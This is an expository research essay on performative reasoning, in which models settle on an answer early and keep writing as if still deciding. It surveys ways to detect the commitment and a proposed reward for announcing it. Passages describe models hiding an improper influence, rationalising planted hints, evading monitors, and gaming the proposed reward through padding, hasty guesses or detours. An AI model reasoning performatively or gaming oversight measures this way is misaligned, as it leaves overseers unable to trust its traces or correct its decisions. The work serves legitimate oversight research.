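# Training reasoning models to announce when they have already decided

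## What it means for a model to decide before it says so

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. AI companies and outside evaluators read traces to learn how a model reached an answer and whether anything improper influenced it. They mostly assume that a model still comparing options in its trace has not yet chosen one. This assumption is wrong when the model settles on an answer early and keeps writing as though the question were open.

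Take an invented case. A school gives a model the file on three bids to resurface its car park and asks for a recommendation. The model writes:

1. There are three bids, from firms A, B and C.
2. A asks £48,000, B £52,000 and C £50,000.
3. The file also holds an email in which the head teacher hopes B will get the job.
4. Price first. A is the cheapest.
5. The gap between A and B is under ten per cent, though.
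6. A needs three weeks. B and C need two.
7. Three weeks would still fit into the summer holiday.
8. B and C offer a five-year warranty, A only four.
9. C looks strong: cheaper than B, with the same warranty.
10. B has worked for two schools before, and C has not.
11. It is close between B and C.
12. Experience tips it. I recommend B.

Suppose a tester cuts the trace after each step and makes the model answer at once, which is called forced answering. After steps 1 and 2 the answers vary, but from step 3 onward the answer is always B. Step 3 is then the commitment point, the earliest step at which further reasoning no longer changes the answer under the chosen test. The announcement, where the model states that it has settled and on which answer, comes only at step 12. The disclosure gap between the two is nine steps. The text in that gap is performative reasoning, which looks like deliberation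 but comes after the commitment and does not reveal it.

An overseer reading this trace would wrongly believe that the choice stayed open until the end, that B's experience with schools settled it, and that a lower price from C might have changed the outcome. The overseer might confirm that B had worked for two schools and then approve the recommendation.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with public weights, did something similar on a multiple-choice question about the term "New World Order". In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the model's answer from its internal activations. The probe gave one option a probability above 90% from the start of the reasoning. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times while the probe's reading did not change. Such cases are not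 rare. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) examined five models and found that 41–52% of reasoning tokens came after the model had first reached its final answer. However, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) cautions that a model has not always settled on an answer that a test can extract early.

### Why overseers read traces

The best-known argument for relying on traces is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. It recommends using an automated monitor, typically a second language model, to read the trace and flag anything suspicious so that a developer can block the action or investigate it. Models that exploit a flaw in their training task have often written beforehand that they would do so, in phrases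 as plain as "Let's hack".

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning can work. The first is that a model needs to think in text on hard tasks. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, information moves up through the layers as the model produces a token, and it can return to the lower layers only as written text that the model reads back. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text. The second reason is that a model tends to think aloud even on easier tasks that it could do without the text, though Korbak and colleagues consider this tendency a less robust basis for monitoring. When a model commits to an answer early, the answer no longer depends on further text, so only this tendency makes the remaining steps informative.

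Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity fragile because it depends on how companies train models today. Much more reinforcement learning could push traces away from readable English, and new architectures that reason in continuous internal states might leave no written trace. Rewards on the final output can also affect the trace, since the same weights produce both. The risk most relevant here is that a developer may reward features of the trace itself, such as brevity or inoffensive content, and the text may then reflect the model's decisions less well. Korbak and colleagues still think some rewards of this kind could make models reason more safely, and they ask for research on the trade-off. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) repeated the warning on behalf of the industry and recommended that developers weigh monitorability when deciding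 what to build and release.

### What an outcome reward leaves out

A reasoning model learns most of the habits in its trace through reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model attempts a problem whose answer a program can verify, such as a maths question, and training makes successful attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method in detail. DeepSeek rewarded the first version of the model for correct answers and for following a set format, "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself".

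The algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question the model produces a group of $G$ rollouts, a rollout being one complete trace with its answer. DeepSeek used 16. Each rollout $i$ earns a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm converts it into an advantage, a score relative to the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

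Training then raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. To keep the model from changing too much at once, the algorithm clips large changes in probability and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. The example below shows the arithmetic for an invented group of four rollouts, first with a reward for correctness alone and then with an extra 0.5 for any rollout that commits early and promptly says so.

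| Rollout | Course of the trace | Reward | Advantage | Reward with bonus | Advantage with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works its way to the right answer at step 11 | 1 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 2 | Settles on the right answer at step 3, deliberates until step 12 | 1 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 3 | Settles on the right answer at step 3, says so, then checks it | 1 | 0.58 | 1.5 | 1.15 |
| 4 | Works its way to a wrong answer | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.61 |

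When the reward is correctness alone, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = 0.58 regardless of how the model reached it. GRPO in this form also gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so it reinforces the idle deliberation in rollout 2 as strongly as the step that settled the answer. Boppana and colleagues describe this using the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative speech. An outcome reward usually encourages relevance and well-supported statements, because they help to produce right answers, but it does not encourage the model to be concise or to disclose that it has already decided.

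The bonus doubles the advantage of rollout 3. It also lowers the advantage of rollout 1, which had no early decision to disclose, so a bonus this crude rewards the model for deciding early as well as for disclosing the decision.

Easy questions exaggerate the effect. If all four rollouts are right, their rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, a limitation of GRPO that *RePO* (2025) points out. If one of the four then gets a bonus, its advantage rises to 1.73 and the others fall to −0.58. The formula divides by the standard deviation, so a bonus of 0.01 produces the same advantages as a bonus of 0.5. More generally, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO gives extra weight to questions on which the rollouts barely differ in reward. Boppana and colleagues found performative reasoning mostly on easy recall questions, where even a tiny bonus for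 announcements could supply nearly all of the training signal.

### Faithful, monitorable, legible

Whether an announcement improves a trace depends on whether an overseer wants the trace to be more faithful, monitorable or legible. Faithfulness is how well the trace reflects the process that produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a monitor can use the trace to predict or flag the model's behaviour. Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the text, whether or not it is true.

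The car-park trace is fully legible but very unfaithful to how the model decided. How well it can be monitored depends on the monitor's task. A monitor asked at step 9 which firm will win would probably name C. A monitor that flags any file containing a superior's wishes would catch the case, even though the model never states that the email affected its decision.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) scores legibility from 0 to 4 and allows a full score even for a trace that is uninformative about the final answer. It separately scores coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the output. DeepSeek trained R1 for legibility directly. The model tended to mix English and Chinese, so the company added a reward for the share of words in the target language. This made the traces more readable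 and slightly reduced performance, but the reward did not depend on whether the traces were true.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguished the other two properties, faithfulness and monitorability. They told a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that an expert endorsed a wrong option. Their monitor correctly identified whether this hint had changed the answer in all 22 cases of a balanced set. But a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, and seven attempts to locate the hint's effect inside the network failed. The monitoring therefore succeeded, but the faithfulness of the traces remained unknown, even though 73% of them mentioned the expert.

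In a companion experiment, the same model looked for vulnerabilities in code. Suppressing an internal direction associated with identifying a vulnerability changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is borderline evidence that the written reasoning corresponded to something inside the model. Yet a jury of three language models, which also saw the reference answer, graded the analyses with only 42% accuracy, when marking every one correct would have scored 53%. The samples are small, but they are enough to show that neither good monitoring results nor evidence of faithfulness can substitute for the other.

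*Drop the Act* (2026) separates temporal faithfulness (whether the model stops writing once its answer is recoverable) from logical (whether the stated premises entail the answer) and causal faithfulness (whether the visible steps caused the computation). A valid proof with a long restatement at the end fails only on timing. An announcement also mainly concerns timing. If the model wrote "I have settled on B" at step 3, it would accurately report when it decided but not why, though the decision would at least appear right beside the email.

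### When an early decision does harm

Deciding early is not wrong in itself. A student who sees the answer to an exam problem at a glance may still write out the derivation, because the examiner wants to see it and because writing it out may expose a mistake. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) likewise accepts early decisions from models choosing whether to answer or refuse a request, since some prompts are so clear that the right decision is trivial. An overseer should worry when the thinking only rationalises a decision already made. In the paper's tests, 70–97% of prompts got the same label, refusal or compliance, whether or not the model thought first.

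Text written after a model has decided does harm when a reader needs to know what determined the answer and the text gives a different reason. Sometimes the real cause is a shortcut. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 rollouts, and a large thinking budget hardly helped. One trace covered walking speed, weather and effort, but only briefly mentioned where the car was. A reader who knew that the answer had come first, probably from the rule of thumb that short trips are better on foot, would know which premise to check.

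Jo also found signs in the activations that the model leaned toward walking before it wrote its answer. That evidence comes from 22 rollouts of one question. Five of the six rollouts that ended with "drive" had also leaned toward walking, so an early leaning doesn't always determine the answer.

Planted hints are a harder case, because the model may appear to have reached its answer by reasoning. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) studied models that argue for a hinted answer without acknowledging the hint. A probe applied before the model had written any reasoning detected this rationalization about as well as a monitor that read the full trace. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) instead biased the model internally, by pushing its activations toward or away from calling an external tool. This flipped the behaviour in 7–79% of examples, depending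 on the model and test. When the decision flipped, the model often justified the new decision in its trace.

### The proposal and what it might produce

One response is to reward the model for announcing its decision during reinforcement learning. A detector would estimate the commitment point of each rollout, and the reward would rise when the model states, at that point or soon after, that it has settled and on which answer. The model could then stop, or continue checking its answer and label that text as checking. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a model this way, so much of the case rests on closely related work. For example, *When to Think, When to Speak* (2026) trains a model to choose when to release parts of its answer to a user, but it aims to better balance accuracy and delay and does not consider an overseer.

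The hopeful prediction is that the trace becomes more informative. Probes can often read the coming answer early, so the information is already inside the model, but an outcome reward gives the model no reason to write it down. On this view, a suitable reward would provide one. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct support. It reports that rewarding traces for carrying information about the output increased monitorability, even in models whose traces earlier training had degraded.

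The rival prediction is that the model learns to satisfy the measure. It might write "I have settled on B" wherever that sentence tends to earn the bonus, whatever its internal state. Or it might announce its decisions on harmless questions and keep quiet about the head teacher's email. Anwar and colleagues list this second possibility among the things monitorability training must avoid, and concede that no training objective can guarantee against it. Their own method gives the model no feedback from a monitor, so the model isn't exposed to a particular monitor it could learn to evade. A reward for announcements would lose that protection because it would have to rely on a particular detector. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) argues that reasoning happens mainly in hidden states that the text only partly reports. If so, the worry is greater, because an announcement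 is part of that text and can also be wrong.

A shrinking disclosure gap would not show what training had changed in the model. Anwar and colleagues distinguish revelation, in which the model behaves as before but exposes its strategy, from replacement, in which both the reasoning and the behaviour change. Under revelation, the car-park model still picks B because of the email, but admits at step 3 that it has chosen. Under replacement, it no longer decides at step 3, but compares the bids and perhaps picks C. An overseer might welcome either change, but a model that had only learned to produce the admission on cue could show the same small gap.

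Telling a model that reports its own state from one that has learned a cue takes tests that the reward didn't use. If training used forced answering to detect decisions, testers can check the announcements with a probe afterwards. They can also plant new hints after training and count how often the model makes no announcement on those questions. Or they can delete the email from the file. A model that reports its own state should then announce its choice later, when it now decides, whereas a model that has learned a cue may still announce at step 3.

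## How an early decision is detected

To find when a model made a decision, researchers compare the answer it would give at successive points in its trace with the answer a reader could infer from the text up to each point. Testing what a reader could infer is fairly easy. To learn what the model would answer, researchers have to interrupt it, rerun it or examine its activations, and these methods can place the same decision at quite different steps.

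### Five measures

Forced answering, the test in the car-park example, only requires that the tester can insert text into the model's output. The tester cuts the reasoning short and adds the marker that ends it and begins the answer, so the model has to give one. Boppana and colleagues ended the inserted text just before the option letter and recorded the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. Repeating this after every step produces a sequence of answers. The tester has to assume that the interruption brings out an answer the model already favoured. The method also works better for short answers, which a program can compare, than for essays or long plans.

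The sequence of forced answers can fluctuate. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence of a trace. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B, a small open reasoning model, changed its forced answer 3.6 times on average, but it often returned to its earlier answer within three sentences. When they counted only answers that lasted for several sentences in a row, the average fell to 0.6 changes.

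Sampling several forced answers at each point gives a steadier reading. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, took five samples every 30 tokens and calculated

$$c(t) = \frac{\text{number of forced answers after } t \text{ tokens that match the model's final answer}}{5}$$

The test counted the model as committed from the first point where $c(t)$ reached 0.8, or four matches out of five. A model with 3 billion parameters solved 50 school-level maths problems, once normally and once with the answer supplied as a hint. The median trace reached the threshold after 73% of its length without the hint and after 3% with it. The hint stayed in the prompt during the forced answers, so the model could copy it, but an overseer would want to catch that behaviour too.

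A model may give the correct answer when asked partway through its reasoning but a wrong one when asked later. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* therefore distinguishes availability, where the model gives the correct answer if asked at a given point, from commitment, where it also does so at every later point tested. The paper discards responses in which the model resumes its calculation instead of answering, because any answer it then reached would depend partly on work done after the point being tested.

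In free continuation, the tester cuts the trace, lets the model finish its reasoning from there several times, and counts how many runs end in the same answer. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, sampled eight continuations at every tenth of the trace. This method needs no access to the weights and doesn't interrupt the reasoning with foreign text, but it takes far more computation than forcing an answer. It also assumes that if the continuations agree on an answer, the model had already settled on it at the cut.

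A probe needs only the model's activations, not extra text. Boppana and colleagues used attention probes, which combine the activations from all tokens so far using learned weights. They trained one for each layer of the model, on randomly shortened traces labelled with the answer the model eventually gave. For DeepSeek-R1, the best probe predicted that answer with 88% accuracy, averaged over all positions in the trace. A linear probe, which looked at a single token, reached 32%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. An attention probe trained on random labels was 28% accurate, which suggests that the successful probe was detecting information in the model rather than solving the questions itself. This method requires access to the weights, finished traces for training and, in this design, a fixed list of possible answers, which limits its use.

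The last measure uses a monitor that, like a reader, sees only the text up to a given step and predicts which answer the model will choose. Boppana and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the monitor. They told it not to solve the question, to treat discussion of an option as neutral, and to return "N/A" unless the text clearly favored one option. These instructions delay the monitor's prediction, so a less cautious monitor would find a smaller gap in the same traces. A monitor can also infer a choice that the model never states, so its prediction is a looser standard than an announcement.

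### One trace, several commitment points

Suppose a shop cuts the price of an £80 coat by 25% and then raises the new price by 25%. A model must say whether the coat now costs £60, £75, £80 or £100, and it reaches the right answer, £75, in ten steps. The table gives invented readings for each step. The forced and free columns count how many of five samples gave £75.

| Step | Text | Forced | Free | Probe on £75 | Monitor |
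|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The coat starts at £80. | 0 | 4 | 30% | N/A |
| 2 | There is a cut of 25%, then a rise of 25%. | 0 | 5 | 35% | N/A |
| 3 | The rise applies to a lower price, so they don't cancel. | 2 | 5 | 70% | N/A |
| 4 | A quarter of 80 is 20, which leaves 60. | 1 | 5 | 92% | N/A |
| 5 | A quarter of 60 is 15. | 5 | 5 | 96% | N/A |
| 6 | Or is the rise 25% of the original price? | 3 | 4 | 91% | N/A |
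| 7 | No, the question says the new price. | 5 | 5 | 97% | N/A |
| 8 | This could still be a trick question. | 5 | 5 | 98% | N/A |
| 9 | £80 looks right, since the percentages match. | 5 | 5 | 98% | £80 |
| 10 | No, I have settled on £75. | 5 | 5 | 99% | £75 |

With a threshold of four out of five, the forced answers agree on £75 at step 5, fall below the threshold at step 6, and agree again from step 7 to the end. The commitment point is therefore step 7. The announcement comes at step 10, so the disclosure gap is three steps. Steps 8 and 9 are performative, and step 9 leads the monitor to the wrong prediction.

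A tester who accepted the first crossing would place the decision at step 5, with a gap of five steps. The probe, with a threshold of 90%, would place it at step 4, with a gap of six, and free continuation would place it at step 1, with a gap of nine.

Free continuation gives a misleadingly early date for the decision. Nearly every continuation from step 1 ends at £75 because the sum is easy, but each one still does the arithmetic after step 1. Forced answering errs in the opposite direction at step 4, where the model mostly answers £60 because it has just written that number.

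### The model's own answer or the correct one

In the coat example, the model gives the correct answer, £75. If it had answered £80, a tester would have to choose which of the two answers to measure commitment against. The model might have committed to £80 at step 2, on the assumption that equal percentages cancel, but a test that looked for commitment to £75 would find none.

Methods differ in whether they need an answer key. *Drop the Act*, which uses its measure in training, places the commitment point at the first step where the model, if forced to answer, answers correctly. It treats a trace that never reaches that point as uncommitted. TRACE, an earlier method for catching reward hacking, similarly measures how early a trace can be cut off and still earn a high reward. Shen and colleagues designed their measure as an alternative that needs no answer key.

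A measure that detects commitment by checking for the correct answer records none when a model settles on a wrong one, and these cases may matter most to an overseer. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined image-based multiple-choice questions that a model had answered incorrectly, and scored every option at each quarter of the reasoning. On average, the correct option was slightly ahead at the start, but the wrong option overtook it by the end of the first quarter and stayed ahead.

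Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, measured accuracy and the probability of the eventual answer at every tenth of the trace. Both tended to rise, and the models grew more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard graduate-level science questions, the models answered 7–11% of questions correctly without reasoning but incorrectly after the full trace. On those questions, a tester who looked only for the correct answer would conclude that the model had committed earlier than it did.

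For checking announcements, the model's own answer is a better reference than the correct answer. A model that writes "I have settled on £80" may be reporting its decision accurately even though £80 is the wrong price for the coat. The two references are still related, because stable answers are more often correct. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) regenerated the later part of traces and found that the original answer recurred more often when it was correct.

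### How early models commit

Boppana and colleagues applied forced answering, attention probes and a text monitor to DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B. They used GPQA-Diamond and a cleaned version of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark that mostly tests recall. On MMLU, the probes and forced answers often matched the model's final answer from the beginning, while the monitor did so later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with low agreement and improved more gradually.

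Their performativity rate measures this difference. They fitted a curve to each method's accuracy over the trace and averaged the difference between the two curves' slopes. If a probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 97% (a gain of 0.12) while the monitor's rises from 40% to 95% (a gain of 0.55), the rate is about 0.43. A rate near zero means that the model's answer became easier to read from the text about as fast as it did from the activations.

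| Model and benchmark | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The rate of 0.417 compares the slopes of the probe's and monitor's accuracy curves, so it does not mean that 41.7% of the text was performative. It can also miss a constant gap. If the probe were 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout, the slopes would match and the rate would be zero. The rate is best read alongside the accuracy curves, which for DeepSeek-R1 support the same contrast between easy and hard questions. Early stopping also supports this contrast. When each MMLU trace was ended as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, DeepSeek-R1 kept 97% of its accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens.

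Some apparent deliberation did accompany real uncertainty. The monitor marked turns in the reasoning, meaning steps where the model backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Those traces had 0.020 turns per step, against 0.045 in the rest. GPT-OSS showed a similar pattern. Boppana and colleagues conclude that backtracking tends to mark real shifts of belief. They write in their summary that these turns occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts, but a rate about twice as high supports a weaker claim than that. The link also holds for whole traces but not reliably for single steps. When they looked for a turn within ten steps of a jump in the probe's reading, the results varied with the model, benchmark and test settings.

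Words such as "wait" are even weaker evidence. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) studied three models with 32 billion parameters on five benchmarks. In 84–89% of rollouts, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it proposed that answer five to nine times on average. At least half of the proposals before the last one were immediately followed by a word like "wait" or "but". Such a word seldom signals a new answer, though it may still reflect doubt, since the model's confidence can change while its answer stays the same.

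Models can also commit abruptly. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced an answer after every sentence and recorded $p_i$, the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave after sentence $i$. They then located the largest single rise:

$$\Delta_i = p_i - p_{i-1}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i \Delta_i$$

The point $i^*$ is called the commitment boundary. For GPT-OSS 20B on competition maths, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Before the boundary, the model often had some confidence in other answers, then dropped them. Afterwards, its confidence stayed high, even though many sentences opened with hedges.

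The position of the boundary depended mainly on the model family. Google's Gemma 4 usually reached it after 13–23% of the trace, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43–68%. This result and the finding that easy questions produce more performative reasoning can both be true, because Scalena and colleagues left out every trace where the model was already right without reasoning. That removed many of the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues had found the largest gaps.

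To test whether the boundary was meaningful, researchers altered numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's traces on a set of olympiad-style problems. When they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed 20% of its numbers, the model preserved its answer in 61% of runs. When they kept the full trace and changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it did so in 95%. The later text evidently mattered less, but it still had some effect, since the model kept its answer in only 72% of runs when half of the later numbers were changed. The comparison also somewhat favours the condition with changes after the boundary, because the model still had an intact derivation to rely on.

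Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader study in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, covering nine models and seven benchmarks. They used a logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to its intermediate activations to get a probability for each token. They counted the model as committed when the correct answer's token had a probability above 0.3, and counted the answer as visible once it had appeared anywhere in the text. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps. Agreement ranged from 4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning benchmark to 92% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on a knowledge benchmark.

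The study attributes 58.0% of the mismatches to text that continues after the model has committed to an answer. Two checks support this. Cutting a trace at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step, and replacing the text of such steps left accuracy almost unchanged. But the category includes any mismatched step where the probability of the correct answer barely changes, and in 85% of cases that probability had not locked on at least two steps before the answer appeared. The lens may therefore have failed to detect the answer at some of these steps. Because the lens tracks the correct answer, the study also provides little evidence about early commitment to a wrong one.

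The type of task may explain much of the disagreement between studies. Datta and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B changed its forced answer on only 32% of questions overall, and wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. But the answer stayed the same throughout on 98% of questions that required choosing a software tool, compared with 19% of maths problems. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found even less early commitment in small Qwen 2.5 models on school-level maths, where answers took shape gradually. Of the problems they eventually got right, the models could answer fewer than 4% correctly after the first step.

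### When the measures disagree

A model forced to answer may guess before it has a settled view. With four options, a blind guess will match the final answer about one time in four, and an informed hunch will match more often. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model predicted real events with and without reasoning. Its immediate answer matched its usual reasoned answer on 67% of questions, but this agreement alone doesn't show early commitment, because the underlying probabilities were often spread over several candidates until reasoning narrowed the choice. A tester can reduce the risk of mistaking a guess for a decision by requiring a high probability and checking that the answer persists.

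The wording around a forced answer can also affect which answer the model gives. Qwen3-8B often wrote its answers inside a mathematical box, and Ballon and colleagues found that this formatting biased its forced answers toward option A, so its measured accuracy fell over the last tenth of the trace. Their controls still show that forced answers depend mostly on what the trace contains. Full traces raised accuracy by 18–33 points over no reasoning, while random tokens of the same length changed it by at most about 4 points. Traces borrowed from other questions helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy considerably.

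Forced and free answers can differ sharply at the same point. On a set of competition maths problems, Wang and Zhu cut Qwen3-32B's traces after 10% of their length. For 70% of the problems, at least six of eight free continuations reached the correct answer, but forced answers were correct for only 34%. One problem asked for the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, which is −50. All eight continuations got it right, but the forced answer was 50. In another, the correct answer was 256 and the model gave 4, an intermediate value. The difference shrank from 54 points at 10% of the trace to under 5 at 70%.

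Wang and Zhu explain the gap using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. If $P_{\text{free}}$ and $P_{\text{forced}}$ are the distributions of answers under the two methods, and $a^*$ is the correct answer, then

$$P_{\text{free}}(a^*) - P_{\text{forced}}(a^*) \le d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P_{\text{free}}, P_{\text{forced}})$$

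The inequality holds because the correct answer by itself is one such set. A large gap therefore proves that the forcing text changed the model's behaviour substantially, but not that the model had already chosen the answer its free continuations reached.

Their main result is that 52–88% of reasoning tokens come after the answer is recoverable. However, they measured recoverability by letting the model continue freely from part of its reasoning trace, and it can solve the problem during that continuation. In one control, they gave the model none of the trace and had it start afresh eight times. On the competition maths problems, this worked almost as well as continuing from the first 10% of the trace, with a gap of only 1.4 points. For those problems, early recoverability may mostly show that the model was likely to solve them anyway. The opening text mattered more on GPQA-Diamond, where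 eight fresh attempts scored 14–20 points below the method that used it.

Recoverable answers also sometimes changed later in the trace. For Qwen3-32B on the maths problems, agreement among continuations fell from 81% halfway through the trace to 68% near the end. Qwen3-8B sometimes wrote the correct answer and later replaced it with a wrong one. By the definition of commitment used here, the model had not yet committed in those cases, so the 52–88% range better measures how much text follows a likely answer.

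Forced answering has a related bias toward whatever answer the most recent text suggests. Ballon and colleagues gave stronger models the unfinished, mistaken reasoning of weaker ones. The stronger models often repeated the mistake when made to answer at once, but they frequently recovered when allowed to continue. A tester therefore needs to let the model continue freely in some runs to confirm that the answer will not change later. Finding out the current answer still requires forcing it, despite the risk of bias.

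Probes avoid both problems, but a model may hold information about its coming answer without using it to choose that answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, giving five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible. They recorded activations at the last token before the reasoning, averaged them separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and used the difference between the two averages as a probe.

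The probe's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was above 0.9 on most tasks but only 0.69–0.88 on logical deduction, the task where written reasoning generally helped the models most.

To test whether this early signal affected the answer, Cox and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations while the model was writing. This changed answers far more often than adding random directions of the same size, especially in the bigger models. One model, steered toward "yes", made up the premise that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. The researchers also added the direction while the model was writing its final answer, so part of the effect may have come from changing that answer directly. The direction may also represent a general idea such as "implausible" rather than a decision.

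Such an early answer can still change. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis seldom changed the models' answers. But on the task of spotting anachronisms, inserting a misleading argument made every model change its answer more than half the time, although the probe had predicted the original answer almost perfectly before the reasoning began. A probe that succeeds this early has found the answer the model will probably give, but misleading reasoning may still change it.

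The evidence for reasoning models is thinner. Cox and colleagues tested one, and could sometimes read its answer in advance but could rarely change it by steering. A probe may also be imprecise about timing. Scalena and colleagues trained attention probes to recognise when a model had reached its final answer. On the competition maths problems, the probes usually fired at that point or soon after it, but they hit the exact sentence in only 4–27% of traces, depending on the model. A reward that used such a probe to judge whether an announcement was prompt would have to allow for errors of several sentences.

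## Rewarding the announcement itself

The simplest reward for announcements subtracts a penalty for the disclosure gap from the usual reward for a correct answer. The formula below is an illustration and does not come from a published experiment:

$$R = \text{correct} - \lambda\,\frac{|a - c|}{T}$$

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $c$ is the commitment point, $a$ is the step of the announcement, and $T$ is the number of steps in the trace. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much disclosure matters relative to correctness. Only the first announcement counts. If the model makes no announcement, or names an answer it later abandons, $a$ equals $T$.

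Suppose a model settles on the right answer at step 4 of a 20-step trace and announces it at step 16. The gap is 12 steps, or 0.6 of the trace. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the penalty is 0.3, so the model earns 0.7 instead of 1. Four changes in its behaviour would bring the penalty to zero.

| Behaviour | $c$ | $a$ | $T$ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settles early and announces late (the old habit) | 4 | 16 | 20 | 0.3 |
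| Announces as soon as it has settled | 4 | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| Postpones the measured commitment | 16 | 16 | 20 | 0 |
| Names a guess at once and sticks to it | 1 | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Ends the trace when it has an answer | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The developer wanted the model to announce its answer as soon as it had settled on one. The formula gives the same reward to the other three.

A model can postpone the measured commitment because forced answers lean toward whatever it has just written. If it mentions a rival option every few steps, its forced answers may keep changing long after its own choice is fixed. The model doesn't have to plan this, because some rollouts will happen to contain such detours, and training will reinforce them for their smaller gaps. *Drop the Act* never shows the model the forced-answer prompt during reinforcement learning, so the model can't learn to recognise the test. That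 precaution would not help here, because the reward would still favour any text that makes the forced answers unstable. Genuine deliberation until step 16 would also bring the penalty to zero, and some experiments encourage it by penalising early commitment directly.

A model that names a guess at step 1 is accurately announcing a hasty decision. Ending the trace at step 4 saves computation, but the reader loses any checking that would have followed. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied models choosing moves on a grid and found that words related to checking were 3.7 times as dense after commitment as before it.

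Padding also lowers the penalty, because the formula divides by the length of the trace. If the model still announces 12 steps late but writes 40 steps instead of 20, the penalty falls from 0.3 to 0.15.

*When to Think, When to Speak* warns of a similar problem, that rewarding models for showing users something early can encourage filler and premature answers. Its training examples therefore show part of the answer only once the reasoning so far entails it. The same check would reject an honest announcement in the car-park trace, because at step 3 the model has settled on B but has written nothing that supports it.

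### Whether training would find the honest policy

The correctness term gives some protection against guessing. Suppose a model gets a hard question right 80% of the time after full reasoning and 55% of the time by guessing. With the old habit, its average reward is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The average is 0.55 if it guesses at once and 0.8 if it reasons fully and announces its decision promptly. This last, honest policy is best, but guessing already beats the old habit. On easy questions, where a guess is as accurate as a reasoned answer, the honest policy has no advantage over guessing.

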